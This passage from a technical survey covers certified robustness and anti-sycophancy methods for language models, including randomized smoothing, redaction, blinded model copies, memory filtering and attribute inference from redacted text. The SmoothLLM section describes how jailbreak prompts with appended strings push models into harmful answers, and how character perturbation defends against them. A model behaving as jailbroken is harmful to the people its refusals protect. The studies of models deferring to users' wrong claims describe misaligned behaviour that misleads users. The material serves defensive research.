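Another way to make δ computable is to hide most of the message. Suppose a system shows the base model 4 randomly chosen words of a 20-word message and masks the rest. If two messages differ in one word, the base model sees the same thing unless that word is among the four, which happens with probability 4/20, so δ is at most 0.2. In general, for n words of which s stay visible and d differ:

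δ ≤ 1 − C(n−d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. For two changed words the limit is 0.37, and for three it is 0.51. Since the winner needs a share above ½ + δ, even a unanimous vote cannot certify three changes. Keeping fewer words would help the certificate, but the base model already has to decide who pays from fragments such as "boiler … my … pay … right".

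*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep the text readable. It uses a language model to pick out the most important words, replaces a random selection with synonyms, discards variants whose meaning seems to have changed, and takes a vote over the answers to the rest. With ChatGPT-3.5 as the base model and 1,000 variants per text, the certificate covered an average of 1.58 changed words for the sentiment of film-review sentences, 3.51 for news topics and 1.16 for grade-school math problems. In a separate test with Vicuna, a small open model, the system was right on 91.0% of unaltered film reviews and 84.3% of unaltered news items.

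These certificates rest on assumptions that the system may not meet. The rule requires a lead of more than 2γδ, where γ is the chance that the answer changes when a changed word is visible. Setting γ to 1 would always be safe. Wang and colleagues instead set it to roughly the winner's own share, assuming that whether a changed word is visible is unrelated to the model's answer. In the 20-word example with two changes and an 85% share, the safe setting gives 0.85 − 0.37 = 0.48, which is below the one half needed for a certificate, while the approximation gives 0.85 − 0.85 × 0.37 = 0.54, which is above it. The proof also requires that a replacement not depend on the word it replaces, but a synonym does. Finally, the count covers changes to the shortened text, and editing the original message could alter which words remain after shortening.

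Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *AdaptDel* that synonym certificates such as SAFER's do not cover inserted or deleted words. Their own certificate covers any mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions, up to a total number of edits. The system deletes words at random and closes the gaps, so messages of different lengths can shrink to the same text. For example, "The boiler broke" and "The old boiler broke" can both become "boiler broke". It deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts, because they can lose more and still be understood.

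The base model in these tests was RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, trained to classify the shortened texts. The system used 1,000 shortened copies for each prediction and 4,000 for each certificate, and deleted at least 90% of the words:

| Task | Average length | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with AdaptDel | Average edits certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Star rating of reviews | 134 words | 69.3% | 57.0% | 1.0 |
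| Sentiment of film reviews | 231 words | 93.5% | 88.0% | 2.9 |
| Spam detection | 228 words | 98.0% | 97.7% | 6.3 |
| Unreliable news detection | 270 words | 99.2% | 97.9% | 5.7 |

Wrong predictions count as zero certified edits. Spam filtering loses almost nothing, presumably because so many words in a spam message identify it as spam. Star ratings depend on finer distinctions, and at least half of the reviews got no certificate. A higher deletion rate certifies more edits but lowers accuracy. On film reviews, raising the minimum rate from 50% to 95% increased the average number of certified edits from 0.34 to 4.26 and cut accuracy from 94.6% to 85.3%. A tuned version of the method reached 12.4 edits on spam at 96.9% accuracy.

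Counting edits is a poor way to define which messages are equivalent. Changing "The landlord broke the boiler" to "The tenant broke the boiler" takes one edit and can reverse who must pay, so a system certified to give the same answer after any single edit would be wrong about one of the two. Messages with the same meaning can also be many edits apart. Turning "I think my tenant must pay for the broken boiler. Am I right?" into "Boiler's packed up at my rental. That's on the tenant, surely?" takes 13 edits, as many as the first message has words. Huang and colleagues themselves call edit distance a syntactic stand-in for sameness of meaning.

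### Longer answers and mixed inputs

The methods so far assume a short list of possible answers. A chatbot replies in sentences, and two replies that give the same answer rarely match word for word. Seferis and colleagues therefore use a second model to check whether each new reply means the same as an earlier one, group the replies by meaning, and count the votes in each group. Their certificate covers noise in an image shown alongside a question. The wording of the question stays fixed, so the result does not extend to rephrasing.

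The theory allows for mistakes by the judge. If there are two groups and the judge misclassifies a share ε of replies, the true share p follows from the measured share q as p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). For a measured lower bound of 78% and an error rate of 5%, this gives 81%. The corrected bound is higher because random errors in both directions pull the measured share toward one half. Seferis and colleagues conclude that a system can safely use the measured share without knowing ε, as long as ε is below one half. But this assumes that the judge is equally likely to misclassify replies from either group. If it only mistakes dissenting replies for the leading one, the corrected bound is about 77%, so the measured 78% is too high.

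Filters that decide whether a message is safe already have only two answers, which makes them easier to certify. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) replaced random tokens (words or pieces of words) in the input to certify such filters. A filter based on GPT-4o was certified against an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the text. A filter based on Llama 3 8B was certified against an average of 6.41, but only for changes within a set region at the end.

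*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends this to text and images that change together. Separate certificates for the text and the image cannot simply be combined, because each holds only if the other part is unchanged. On memes whose text and image are harmless separately but hateful together, the joint certificate covered an average of 3.07 tokens added at the end. With up to three added tokens and an image change of 0.5 (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), 38% of the examples were still certified. The average fell to 0.33 tokens when the token changes could be anywhere in the text.

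These figures are also weaker than they look. Delattre and colleagues count an example as certified if the probability of the label "unsafe" stays above 0.0046%, a threshold they take from Chen and colleagues, rather than above one half. To benefit from the guarantee, a filter would have to block an input if even one in about 22,000 of its noisy copies were labelled "unsafe". At that rate, a sample of 10,000 copies, the number used to certify each example, would more often than not contain none with that label. Certifying one example took about 500 seconds on a high-end graphics processor.

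### SmoothLLM

The best-known attempt to bring smoothing to chatbots concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give harmful answers that it would normally refuse. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, start from the observation that many such prompts stop working after a few characters change. Their system works in four steps:

1. It makes N copies of the prompt and changes a share q of the characters in each copy at random.
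2. The base model answers every copy.
3. A judge labels each answer harmful or harmless.
4. The system takes the majority label, counting a tie as harmless, and returns a randomly chosen answer with that label.

With more than six copies and random character replacement, the defense cut the success rate of one kind of jailbreak from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1%. On Vicuna and GPT-4, it only halved the success rate of another kind, which relies on the meaning of the prompt.

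The certificate is for jailbreaks that append a string to an otherwise ordinary harmful request. It assumes that the string is "k-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails if at least k of the string's characters change, and works if fewer do. The probability α that one altered copy gets a harmless answer is then just the probability that at least k changes land in the string. Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which m_S belong to the string, and the system alters M of them. The number of altered characters in the string follows the hypergeometric distribution, as when drawing balls from an urn without putting them back:

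P(i altered characters in the string) = C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)

Adding this up from i = k gives α, apart from a small correction for replacements that happen to pick the original character. The chance that the whole vote comes out harmless is the probability of at least N/2 harmless answers in N independent tries, each with probability α. (Robey and colleagues print C(M, i) where the count requires C(m_S, i).)

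For a 240-character prompt that contains a 100-character string, with 24 characters altered and k = 6, α is about 98%. More copies help only if α is above one half. With α = 0.8, ten copies give a harmless result 99.4% of the time, but with α = 0.4 they do so only 37% of the time, which is worse than the 40% for a single copy.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested the assumption in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (November 2025), using the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, and found that it does not hold. Success rates fell steeply with the first few changed characters, then leveled off above zero. For Llama 2 with random replacement, they fitted the curve 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, where k is the number of changed characters, so about 1.3% of attempts still succeed however many characters change. When a block of neighboring characters was replaced instead, the floor was 4.3%.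 Success rates for jailbreaks that work through meaning fell more slowly and leveled off higher, since a sentence with a few typos still means the same thing.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra's revised certificate assumes that once k or more characters have changed, the jailbreak succeeds with probability at most ε, rather than always failing. This multiplies the sum for α by 1 − ε. The result is a lower bound because it counts the jailbreak as succeeding on every copy with fewer than k changes. On the fitted curve, k = 6 is enough for ε = 0.05, which makes α at least 93% in the 240-character example. They recommend ten copies to reach 95% protection, but by their formula two copies give 99.5%, because a tie counts as harmless.

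That high figure depends on how the remaining successes are spread across prompts. The curve averages over many jailbreak prompts, but the formula needs a value of ε for each one. If one prompt in twenty survived every alteration and the other nineteen always failed, the average would still be 5%, but adding copies would never stop the surviving prompt, so overall protection could not exceed 95%. The fitted curve also applies only to one combination of model, jailbreak type and alteration method, and an operator would have to measure it again for any other. In a stricter test, Chen and colleagues found that three models protected by SmoothLLM refused only 62% to 68% of harmful requests, and they suspect the true worst case is lower still.

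Altering characters also makes ordinary questions harder to read. With 5% of the characters changed and 20 copies, accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. On a test of following instructions, performance fell steadily as the percentage of characters changed (q) increased. Robey and colleagues describe a variant that restores the original performance on the instruction test by returning the answer to the unaltered prompt if the majority of answers to the altered copies are harmless. The certificate assumes that the system returns the answer to an altered copy, so it does not cover this variant.

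SmoothLLM certifies resistance to a type of attack, not invariance to rephrasing. It votes only on whether the answers are harmful. If the landlord asks about the boiler, all the answers are harmless and the vote is unanimous, even if eight copies produce "the landlord" and two produce "the tenant". The system then picks one of the ten at random, so it answers "the tenant" one time in five. To stabilize the verdict, it would have to vote on the verdict itself. SemanticSmooth, a related defense, replaces the character changes with paraphrases and other rewrites, but a language model writes them, so their δ is unknown.

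## Experiments that hide the user's opinion or identity

Voting does little to reduce the influence of an opinion that every rephrasing repeats. Several research groups have instead tried to remove the opinion, or the identity of the people involved, from the text before the model answers. Their designs look alike but differ in whether the model that gives the final answer ever sees the removed information. If it doesn't, the guarantee for redaction applies to the extent that the removal is complete. If it does, the model has to disregard something it has read, and researchers can only find out how well it does so by measuring.

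### System 2 Attention

In an early test, described in *System 2 Attention (Is Something You Might Need Too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) had Meta's Llama 2 70B, now a very old model, handle each message in two steps. They first prompted it to extract the part of the user's text that was unbiased and not an opinion, listing the context and the question separately. The model then answered from this extract without the original message. The method's name comes from psychology, where "System 2" means slow, deliberate thinking.

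The main test used 200 trivia prompts in which the user suggests the right answer, suggests a wrong one or doubts the right one, always adding "but I'm really not sure". In one prompt, the user asks which American actor also performs with the band Dogstar and suggests Johnny Depp. Llama agreed and made up a history of Depp's time in the band. After the extraction step removed the suggestion, Llama correctly named Keanu Reeves.

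| What the answering model received | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The message with the opinion | 62.8% |
| The same message and "Answer in an unbiased way" | 71.7% |
| The message with the opinion and the extract | 74.5% |
| The extract only, with the same instruction | 80.3% |
| A message that never contained an opinion | 82.0% |

Giving the model only the extract recovered about nine-tenths of the accuracy lost when prompts included opinions, and with 200 prompts the remaining gap could be due to chance. Keeping the original message next to the extract recovered only three-fifths, because the opinion still influenced the model.

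With only the instruction to be unbiased, the model was 92% accurate when the user suggested the right answer and 38% accurate when the user suggested a wrong one. The two-step version removed most of this difference, but after extraction, correct suggestions no longer raised accuracy above the 82% that the model reached on its own.

The extraction probably let some of the user's suggestions through. When Weston and Sukhbaatar left the instruction to be unbiased out of the second step, correct suggestions began to help again, even though that step sees only the extract. In another test, the extraction seems to have removed too much. The model commented on arguments that the user claimed to like, dislike or have written, and GPT-4 rated the comments for neutrality, with 5 as the most neutral. The score was 2.2 with the user's remark, 3.0 without it and 3.8 after extraction, which may have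 also toned down slanted language in the arguments the model was supposed to judge.

These opinions were also easy to find, because they followed the same few templates. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, phrased opinions in 21 ways, including "My friend said…" and "I read an article that said…". A redaction step instructed to delete the user's opinion could reasonably keep one attributed to an article. Across 14 open models and about 42,600 factual questions, the most harmful phrasing was "We think the answer is…", which cut accuracy by 29 percentage points when the suggested answer was wrong. The next most harmful, which credited an unnamed expert, cut it by 16 points. Every model was most accurate with correct opinions and least accurate with wrong ones, so hiding opinions would still remove a benefit as well as a harm.

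### Asking a model to ignore what it has read

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared several ways of ignoring information, using GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Their first experiment hides the identity of a person the model has to judge in 65 scenarios, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship, where "yes" is always good for the person. A template inserts each combination of two genders and four races, making 520 prompts. It also produces a blind version of each scenario that omits race and gender and refers to the person as "they".

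The researchers recorded the log-odds of "yes" against "no". An increase of 1 multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. They then measured how far each answer was from the answer to the blind version, on average:

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
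| "What would your decision have been if you didn't know…?" | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, and asking directly for the blind decision moved them furthest. In the last row, the user asks the model to rewrite the scenario without race and gender, then to judge only the rewritten version. The researchers wrote that version and inserted it as the model's reply, so bad redaction can't explain the result. As with System 2 Attention, a redacted copy helped little while the original was still in the context.

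A model's answers can be far from its blind answers and still be invariant, for example if the model becomes equally generous to everyone. The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, but both models still favored Black people under all three. With the redacted copy, no significant average difference by race or gender remained, but GPT-4.1 leaned more toward "yes" than when blind, and Qwen leaned less. Averages can hide differences in individual scenarios. In the scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favored men by 0.67 without an instruction and women by 1.95 when asked what it would have decided without knowing.

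The distances probably overstate the practical harm. An increase in log-odds from 5 to 9 raises the probability of "yes" from 99.3% to 99.99%, which changes almost no decisions. Some of the extra distance may also come from the added wording rather than from race and gender. The models also had to answer in one word, without reasoning first.

Newer evidence suggests that models are bad at predicting their own behavior. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how they would behave in nine tests. The predictions correlated with the models' actual behavior at only 0.04. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. Frontier models showed no detectable advantage in self-knowledge. A model asked for its blind decision may therefore be guessing what a typical AI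 assistant would say.

### Calling a blinded copy

A program doesn't need to guess, because it can run the model again without the information. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool for this, which works as follows:

1. The model reads the full scenario.
2. It writes a redacted prompt and sends it to a fresh copy of itself.
3. The copy answers without seeing the earlier conversation.
4. The original model reads that answer and makes the final decision.

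Only the copy in step 3 is blind, and only if step 2 worked. The models used the tool in a minority of cases, and their redactions were often incomplete:

| | Qwen2.5-7B, "ignore" | Qwen2.5-7B, "if you didn't know" | GPT-4.1, "ignore" | GPT-4.1, "if you didn't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts on which the model called its copy | 30% | 8% | 24% | 35% |
| Calls that stated the race | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
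| Calls that stated the gender | 16% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Calls that kept gendered pronouns | 78% | 65% | 33% | 18% |

Most of Qwen's calls revealed the person's gender through "he" or "she". Some calls left out the question, even though the copy could not see the earlier conversation. Newer models may redact better, but even a text without gendered pronouns can contain clues to a person's identity.

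The researchers studied step 4 separately by writing correct redactions and giving the original model the copy's verdict. In the race and gender scenarios, both models mostly adopted that verdict. Their answers were closer to the blind answers than with no instruction, and no significant difference between groups remained.

The second experiment resembles the case of the landlord and the tenant. It uses 60 disputes over matters such as housework, loans and inheritance. Each prompt contains both parties' accounts, one under the heading "My side of the story" and the other under "Their side of the story", and asks which side the model would take. Swapping the headings and the order independently gives 240 prompts. Since the accounts stay the same, averaging over the two orders isolates the effect of who is asking.

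That effect was 16.1 in log-odds for Qwen, which leaned toward the user in all 60 disputes, and 9.3 for GPT-4.1, which leaned against the user in a minority of them. With instructions, the effect stayed above 11 for Qwen and fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 for GPT-4.1, except that telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favor the other party by 5.9.

The blinded copy sees random letters, such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side". Both models usually accepted its verdict, but more often when it favored the user:

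| | Copy sided with the user | Copy sided with the other party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B accepted the verdict | 94% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 accepted the verdict | 83% | 76% |

(Christian and Mazor also give overall rates of 79% for GPT-4.1 and 85% for Qwen. The Qwen figure must contain an error, because an average can't be lower than both of its parts.)

This difference is enough to bring sycophancy back. Suppose a landlord and a tenant both take their dispute to GPT-4.1. If the copy sides with the landlord, the model accepts that verdict 83% of the time when the landlord is asking and 76% when the tenant is. If the copy sides with the tenant, the model overrules it in the landlord's favor 24% of the time when the landlord is asking and 17% when the tenant is. In both cases, the landlord is 7 percentage points more likely to win when the landlord is the user.

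If the model accepts the copy's verdict with probability d₊ when it favors the user and d₋ when it does not, the gap between the two users is d₊ − d₋, whatever the copy tends to decide. For Qwen, the gap is 5 points. A model that overruled the copy equally often in both cases would give verdicts that were noisier but did not depend on who was asking. The published rates are averages, so the gap in a particular dispute could be much larger.

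Sycophancy remained statistically significant under every instruction, though it was far smaller than with instructions alone. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they had seen an unbiased verdict and overruled it. But a model that weighs the copy's verdict against its own would show the same pattern. Its own judgment already favors the user, so it disagrees with the copy more often when the copy favors the other party.

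A designer can avoid the problem by leaving out step 4 and having ordinary code return the copy's verdict. The answer then depends only on the redacted text. But this loses the record of when the model overruled its blind copy, which Christian and Mazor value as a way to detect bias.

### Turning statements into questions

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) removed the user's stance by changing the grammar. They started with 40 debatable yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" They then wrote ten non-question versions of each, for a total of 440 prompts including the originals. Some versions asserted or denied the claim. Others presented it as a belief or firm conviction held by either "I" or "the user".

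GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each prompt ten times, and two of them graded the answers from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults. Answers to questions scored close to zero. Answers to the other prompts scored higher by 24% of the scale, with convictions scoring highest, then beliefs, then plain statements.

The researchers then tried turning statements into questions automatically. In the one-step version, a single prompt tells the model to restate the input as a question and answer that. In the two-step version, one model writes the question and another answers it. The paper reports effects in log-odds, which convert to these ratios:

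| Treatment | Does the answering model see the statement? | Odds of exceeding a given sycophancy score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Yes | 1 |
| Instruction to answer "without being sycophantic" | Yes | 0.54 |
| One-step question | Yes | 0.38 |
| Two-step question | No | 0.19 |

Changing "I believe" to "the user believes", which leaves the belief in the text, did much less. It cut the odds by about a fifth, while the instruction against sycophancy cut them by half on the same kind of prompt.

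Some of the improvement may come from how the study measures sycophancy, since there is little to flatter or agree with when the prompt contains no opinion. The study also didn't check whether users with opposite opinions got the same verdict, as invariance requires. The rewriting step may even produce different questions for these users, and a question such as "Must the tenant pay for the boiler?" still hints at what the landlord believes.

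*Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary for general readers, advises developers to add the rewriting instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This one-step version is easier to deploy, but the original statement stays in the model's input. Dubois and colleagues caution that they tested only single messages on topics without a clear right answer, and that automatic rewriting could subtly change what the user meant.

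### Does the final model see the opinion?

The designs can now be compared by what the model that gives the final answer reads:

| Design | What the final model reads | What invariance depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction to ignore the information | Everything | The model's behavior |
| Redacted copy next to the original | Everything | The model's behavior |
| One-step question | Everything | The model's behavior |
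| Blinded copy, with the original model deciding | Everything, plus the blind verdict | The model's behavior |
| System 2 Attention | The extract | Whether equivalent messages give the same extract |
| Two-step question | The question | Whether equivalent messages give the same question |
| Blinded copy's verdict returned directly | The redacted prompt | Whether equivalent messages give the same redacted prompt |

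Hiding the user's opinion worked better than leaving it in view in both Weston and Sukhbaatar's experiments and those of Dubois and colleagues. None of the studies proved that its redaction step produces identical text for equivalent messages, so even the last three designs guarantee invariance only if it does.

A model can sometimes learn to disregard an opinion it sees. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) followed 500 debate questions with remarks such as "It is certainly the case" or "It is certainly not the case". They gave the model ten worked examples in which it considers the opposite suggestion, then considers what it would answer without any suggestion, and then decides. To measure the effect of the remarks, they divided how often the model answered "yes" after a remark favoring "yes" by how often it did so after a remark favoring "no". With the most confident remarks, the examples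 reduced this ratio from about 25 to 1.05 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The routine worked less well with other models. Gemma 3 4B was still 2.3 times as likely to answer "yes" when nudged toward it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 overcorrected, answering "yes" less than half as often. A plain instruction not to be sycophantic made Llama 4 Scout worse. The ratio compares overall shares of "yes", which can hide changes in individual answers. Still, the result suggests that the failures in Christian and Mazor's study came partly from demanding a one-word answer.

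Models from the second half of 2026 are still easy to sway. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) paired exam questions with claims that contradicted the model's own answers. Half of the claims were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the same claims came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, the rates rose to 27% and 98%. Instructions against sycophancy made the models less responsive to both users and trustworthy sources. Redaction could in principle remove the user's opinion and keep the textbook's claim.

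Shapira and colleagues also told the models, in some runs, that only a private grader would see the answer. This barely changed the effect of a user's wrong claim. The models seem to treat the claim as evidence rather than just agreeing to please the user. That would explain why the claim has to be hidden from the model, and why attributing it to "the user" instead of "I" helps so little.

### Stored profiles and memories

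Deleting an opinion from the message helps little if the application adds it back from a stored profile. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, measured the effect of such profiles on 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and counted how often a model failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised this rate by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

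A different person's profile changed little, so the presence of a profile doesn't explain the effect by itself. The effect of the user's own profile shrank to 3.9 points when a long, unrelated conversation about science and coding came between it and the message. Even without a profile, adding earlier chats that revealed a user's personality raised the rate by 1.7 to 2.6 points, including when the chats came from another user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out when a task calls for factual correction. The study's users are synthetic, so the figures don't show how often this happens in real applications.

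Memory systems, which save short notes from earlier chats, can have a larger effect. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated chats in which a user expresses a misconception, then asked a related question. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any history switched to the user's mistaken view. These are the results for GPT-5.2 with three commercial memory systems:

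| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The full earlier chat | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The notes did more harm than the whole conversation because they tended to keep the user's belief and drop the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the misconception and 42.1% when the assistant had criticized it. The rate fell to 6.9% only when the user had conceded the mistake. Accurate notes were just as influential, and corrected 72% to 87% of the wrong answers to moral questions.

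In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026) tested ways of filtering memories with four small open models. They used *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a set of 1,550 tasks in which the model sometimes needs a memory and sometimes has to disregard it. In their filter, a separate model labels each memory as a belief, a preference or a fact and decides whether the question is factual or personal. A fixed table then determines whether to keep, reword or drop the memory.

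Dropping every memory produced the least sycophancy, but Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was then 13.5%, compared with 44.0% with the filter. Much of that loss was unavoidable, because some of the tasks can't be done without the memory. The filter reduced sycophancy on factual questions for all four models. It did much less when a memory contradicted evidence in the prompt. On those tasks, sycophancy stayed at 80% or more for three of the four models, whether the system used the filter or reworded every memory. Dropping the memories lowered it to between 0% and 44%. The reworded memories carry a warning such as "This records a belief the user holds, not an established fact", but the model can still read the belief.

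The boiler service would not have to choose if it used the two-run arrangement borrowed from secure multi-execution and gave the memories only to the run that writes the advice.

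## How much can still be inferred from redacted text

Some leakage is easy to prevent. Christian and Mazor's models often left "he" or "she" in their redactions, which a simple word list could catch. Other clues are harder to remove because they are part of what the person is saying. Suppose a redaction step has deleted every explicit statement of the user's role from these messages:

| Redacted message | Likely sender | Clue |
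| --- | --- | --- |
| "The boiler at my property has failed. Who must pay?" | Landlord | Tenants rarely say "my property" |
| "No hot water since Tuesday. Who must pay for the boiler?" | Tenant | The writer seems to live there |
| "The boiler passed its inspection in May and has now failed. Who must pay?" | Landlord | Landlords usually arrange inspections |
| "The boiler failed a month after I reported a leak. Who must pay?" | Tenant | Tenants report faults |

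The system could change "my property" to "a rented home" and lose nothing. It can't drop the inspection or the leak so easily, because both are evidence about what caused the fault. People tend to mention the facts that help their own side, so even a neutral list of true facts can show which side wrote it. Dialect, spelling, place names and schools can point to a person's nationality, age or race.

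### What models infer from ordinary text

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to guess eight personal attributes. Its guesses matched human readers' labels 85.5% of the time overall, from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the commuter lives in Melbourne, where drivers use this maneuver.

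The researchers then ran the comments through a commercial redaction tool from Microsoft Azure, which replaced places, ages, organizations and similar details with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell only from about 86% to 55%. Redaction worked best where the user had stated the attribute outright, cutting accuracy from 85.0% to 43.9%. Accuracy fell only from 77.9% to 64.2% where the human readers had needed more reasoning to find the attribute.

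Chatbot histories are just as revealing. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed messages in which users described themselves. Llama 3.3 70B inferred the user's country from the remaining messages with an F1 score of 0.86, gender with 0.76 and age bracket with 0.51. (F1 combines missed and false identifications into one score, where 1 is perfect.) The filter covered statements about age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, so place names may have remained and helped the model infer the country. Most of the signal for country and gender was present in the first 5% of a history.

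The model relied heavily on stereotypes. It associated technical topics with men and mistook half of the women for men. A wrong guess may count as a success for privacy, but it can still break invariance. If a base model mistakes a tenant who writes formally for a landlord, it may answer as it would for a landlord, so two tenants with the same question can get different verdicts.

### Rewriting until the guesses fail

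If a language model can find the clues, it can also help to remove them. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, had one model guess the author's attributes and explain its reasoning, and a second model rewrite the text to remove the clues it had used. They repeated this for up to five rounds. With GPT-4 in both roles, and again as the final attacker, accuracy on 426 Reddit profiles fell as follows:

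| Text given to the attacker | Attributes inferred correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 86.7% |
| After Azure redaction | 66.3% |
| After three rounds of rewriting | 45.3% |
| After five rounds of rewriting | 41.6% |

In a separate test on synthetic comments, people rated from 0 to 1 how well each version kept the original meaning. The rewrites averaged 0.73 and the Azure redactions 0.47, presumably because a rewriter can replace a detail with a vaguer one, while asterisks remove it entirely. The rewrites' score fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

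Broad attributes were easier to infer than narrow ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 could name the right city in 1.3% of cases but the right country in 46.1%. The topic can also be a clue. In one case, the rewriter had removed every mention of the author being a woman, but the attacker still guessed her gender because the text was about shades of lipstick.

A newer system shows how much meaning it can cost to go further. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B to guess and rewrite on the user's own computer. They tested it on 500 texts that reveal personal details through context. A stronger model, GLM-5, tried to infer the attributes and also scored how much of the meaning remained:

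| | Original | Azure redaction | Rewriting by Claude Haiku 4.5 | GRASP, most private round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 100% | 83.8% | 57.1% | 50.0% |
| Age | 91.2% | 86.8% | 71.7% | 53.4% |
| Place of birth | 90.8% | 83.1% | 11.8% | 12.0% |
| Marital status | 90.7% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 52.7% |
| Location | 89.1% | 79.6% | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| Education | 83.4% | 80.2% | 67.4% | 41.7% |
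| Occupation | 62.4% | 56.6% | 26.5% | 11.7% |
| Income | 52.0% | 54.1% | 52.9% | 45.7% |
| **All attributes** | 78.1% | 73.4% | 45.4% | 33.2% |
| **Meaning kept** | 100% | 89.8% | 67.8% | 36.0% |

Place of birth and location can probably be inferred from only a few names and details, which a rewriter can make vaguer. Clues to age and marital status are spread across everything a person talks about, and GLM-5 still inferred both more than half the time from texts that had lost almost two-thirds of their meaning score. A user's role in a boiler dispute is probably more like marital status than place of birth. A service that has to decide who is liable needs more of the message than those texts kept.

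### Different treatment through indirect cues

A clue that survives redaction matters only if the base model responds to it. The best-known evidence that models do respond is a study of dialect by Hofmann and colleagues (2024), recounted in Abdullah and Orji's *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026). Hofmann and colleagues gave language models sentences with the same meaning in African American English and in Standard American English, and measured which adjectives the models associated with the speaker. Most models associated African American English with more negative traits than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded since the 1930s. The same models were comparatively favorable when the text named the speaker's race. Larger models were no better, and training on human feedback widened the gap between the models' associations with the race and with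 the dialect.

Abdullah and Orji repeated the test with ten open models and adjectives for tenants, neighbors and roommates, such as "reliable" and "risky". All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than Standard American English. Standard Nigerian English did better than Standard American English for tenants but worse as the relationship became closer. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, though two native speakers of Nigerian English checked them.

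These biases can grow when a model compares two people. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The tweets in African American English got worse ratings, and the difference was larger when the model saw both versions of a tweet together. This is a concern for a boiler service that shows the base model the landlord's and the tenant's statements side by side. Swapping the order of the statements would not help if only one is in a stigmatized dialect. Fine-tuning models to rate both versions equally reduced the gap for some traits, but not consistently in side-by-side comparisons.

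Both studies measured attitudes, while experiments with résumés come closer to measuring decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added a line to anonymized résumés saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). Although the prompts warned against discrimination, four open models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges. The largest gap in interview rates across this and a related test was 7.6 percentage points.

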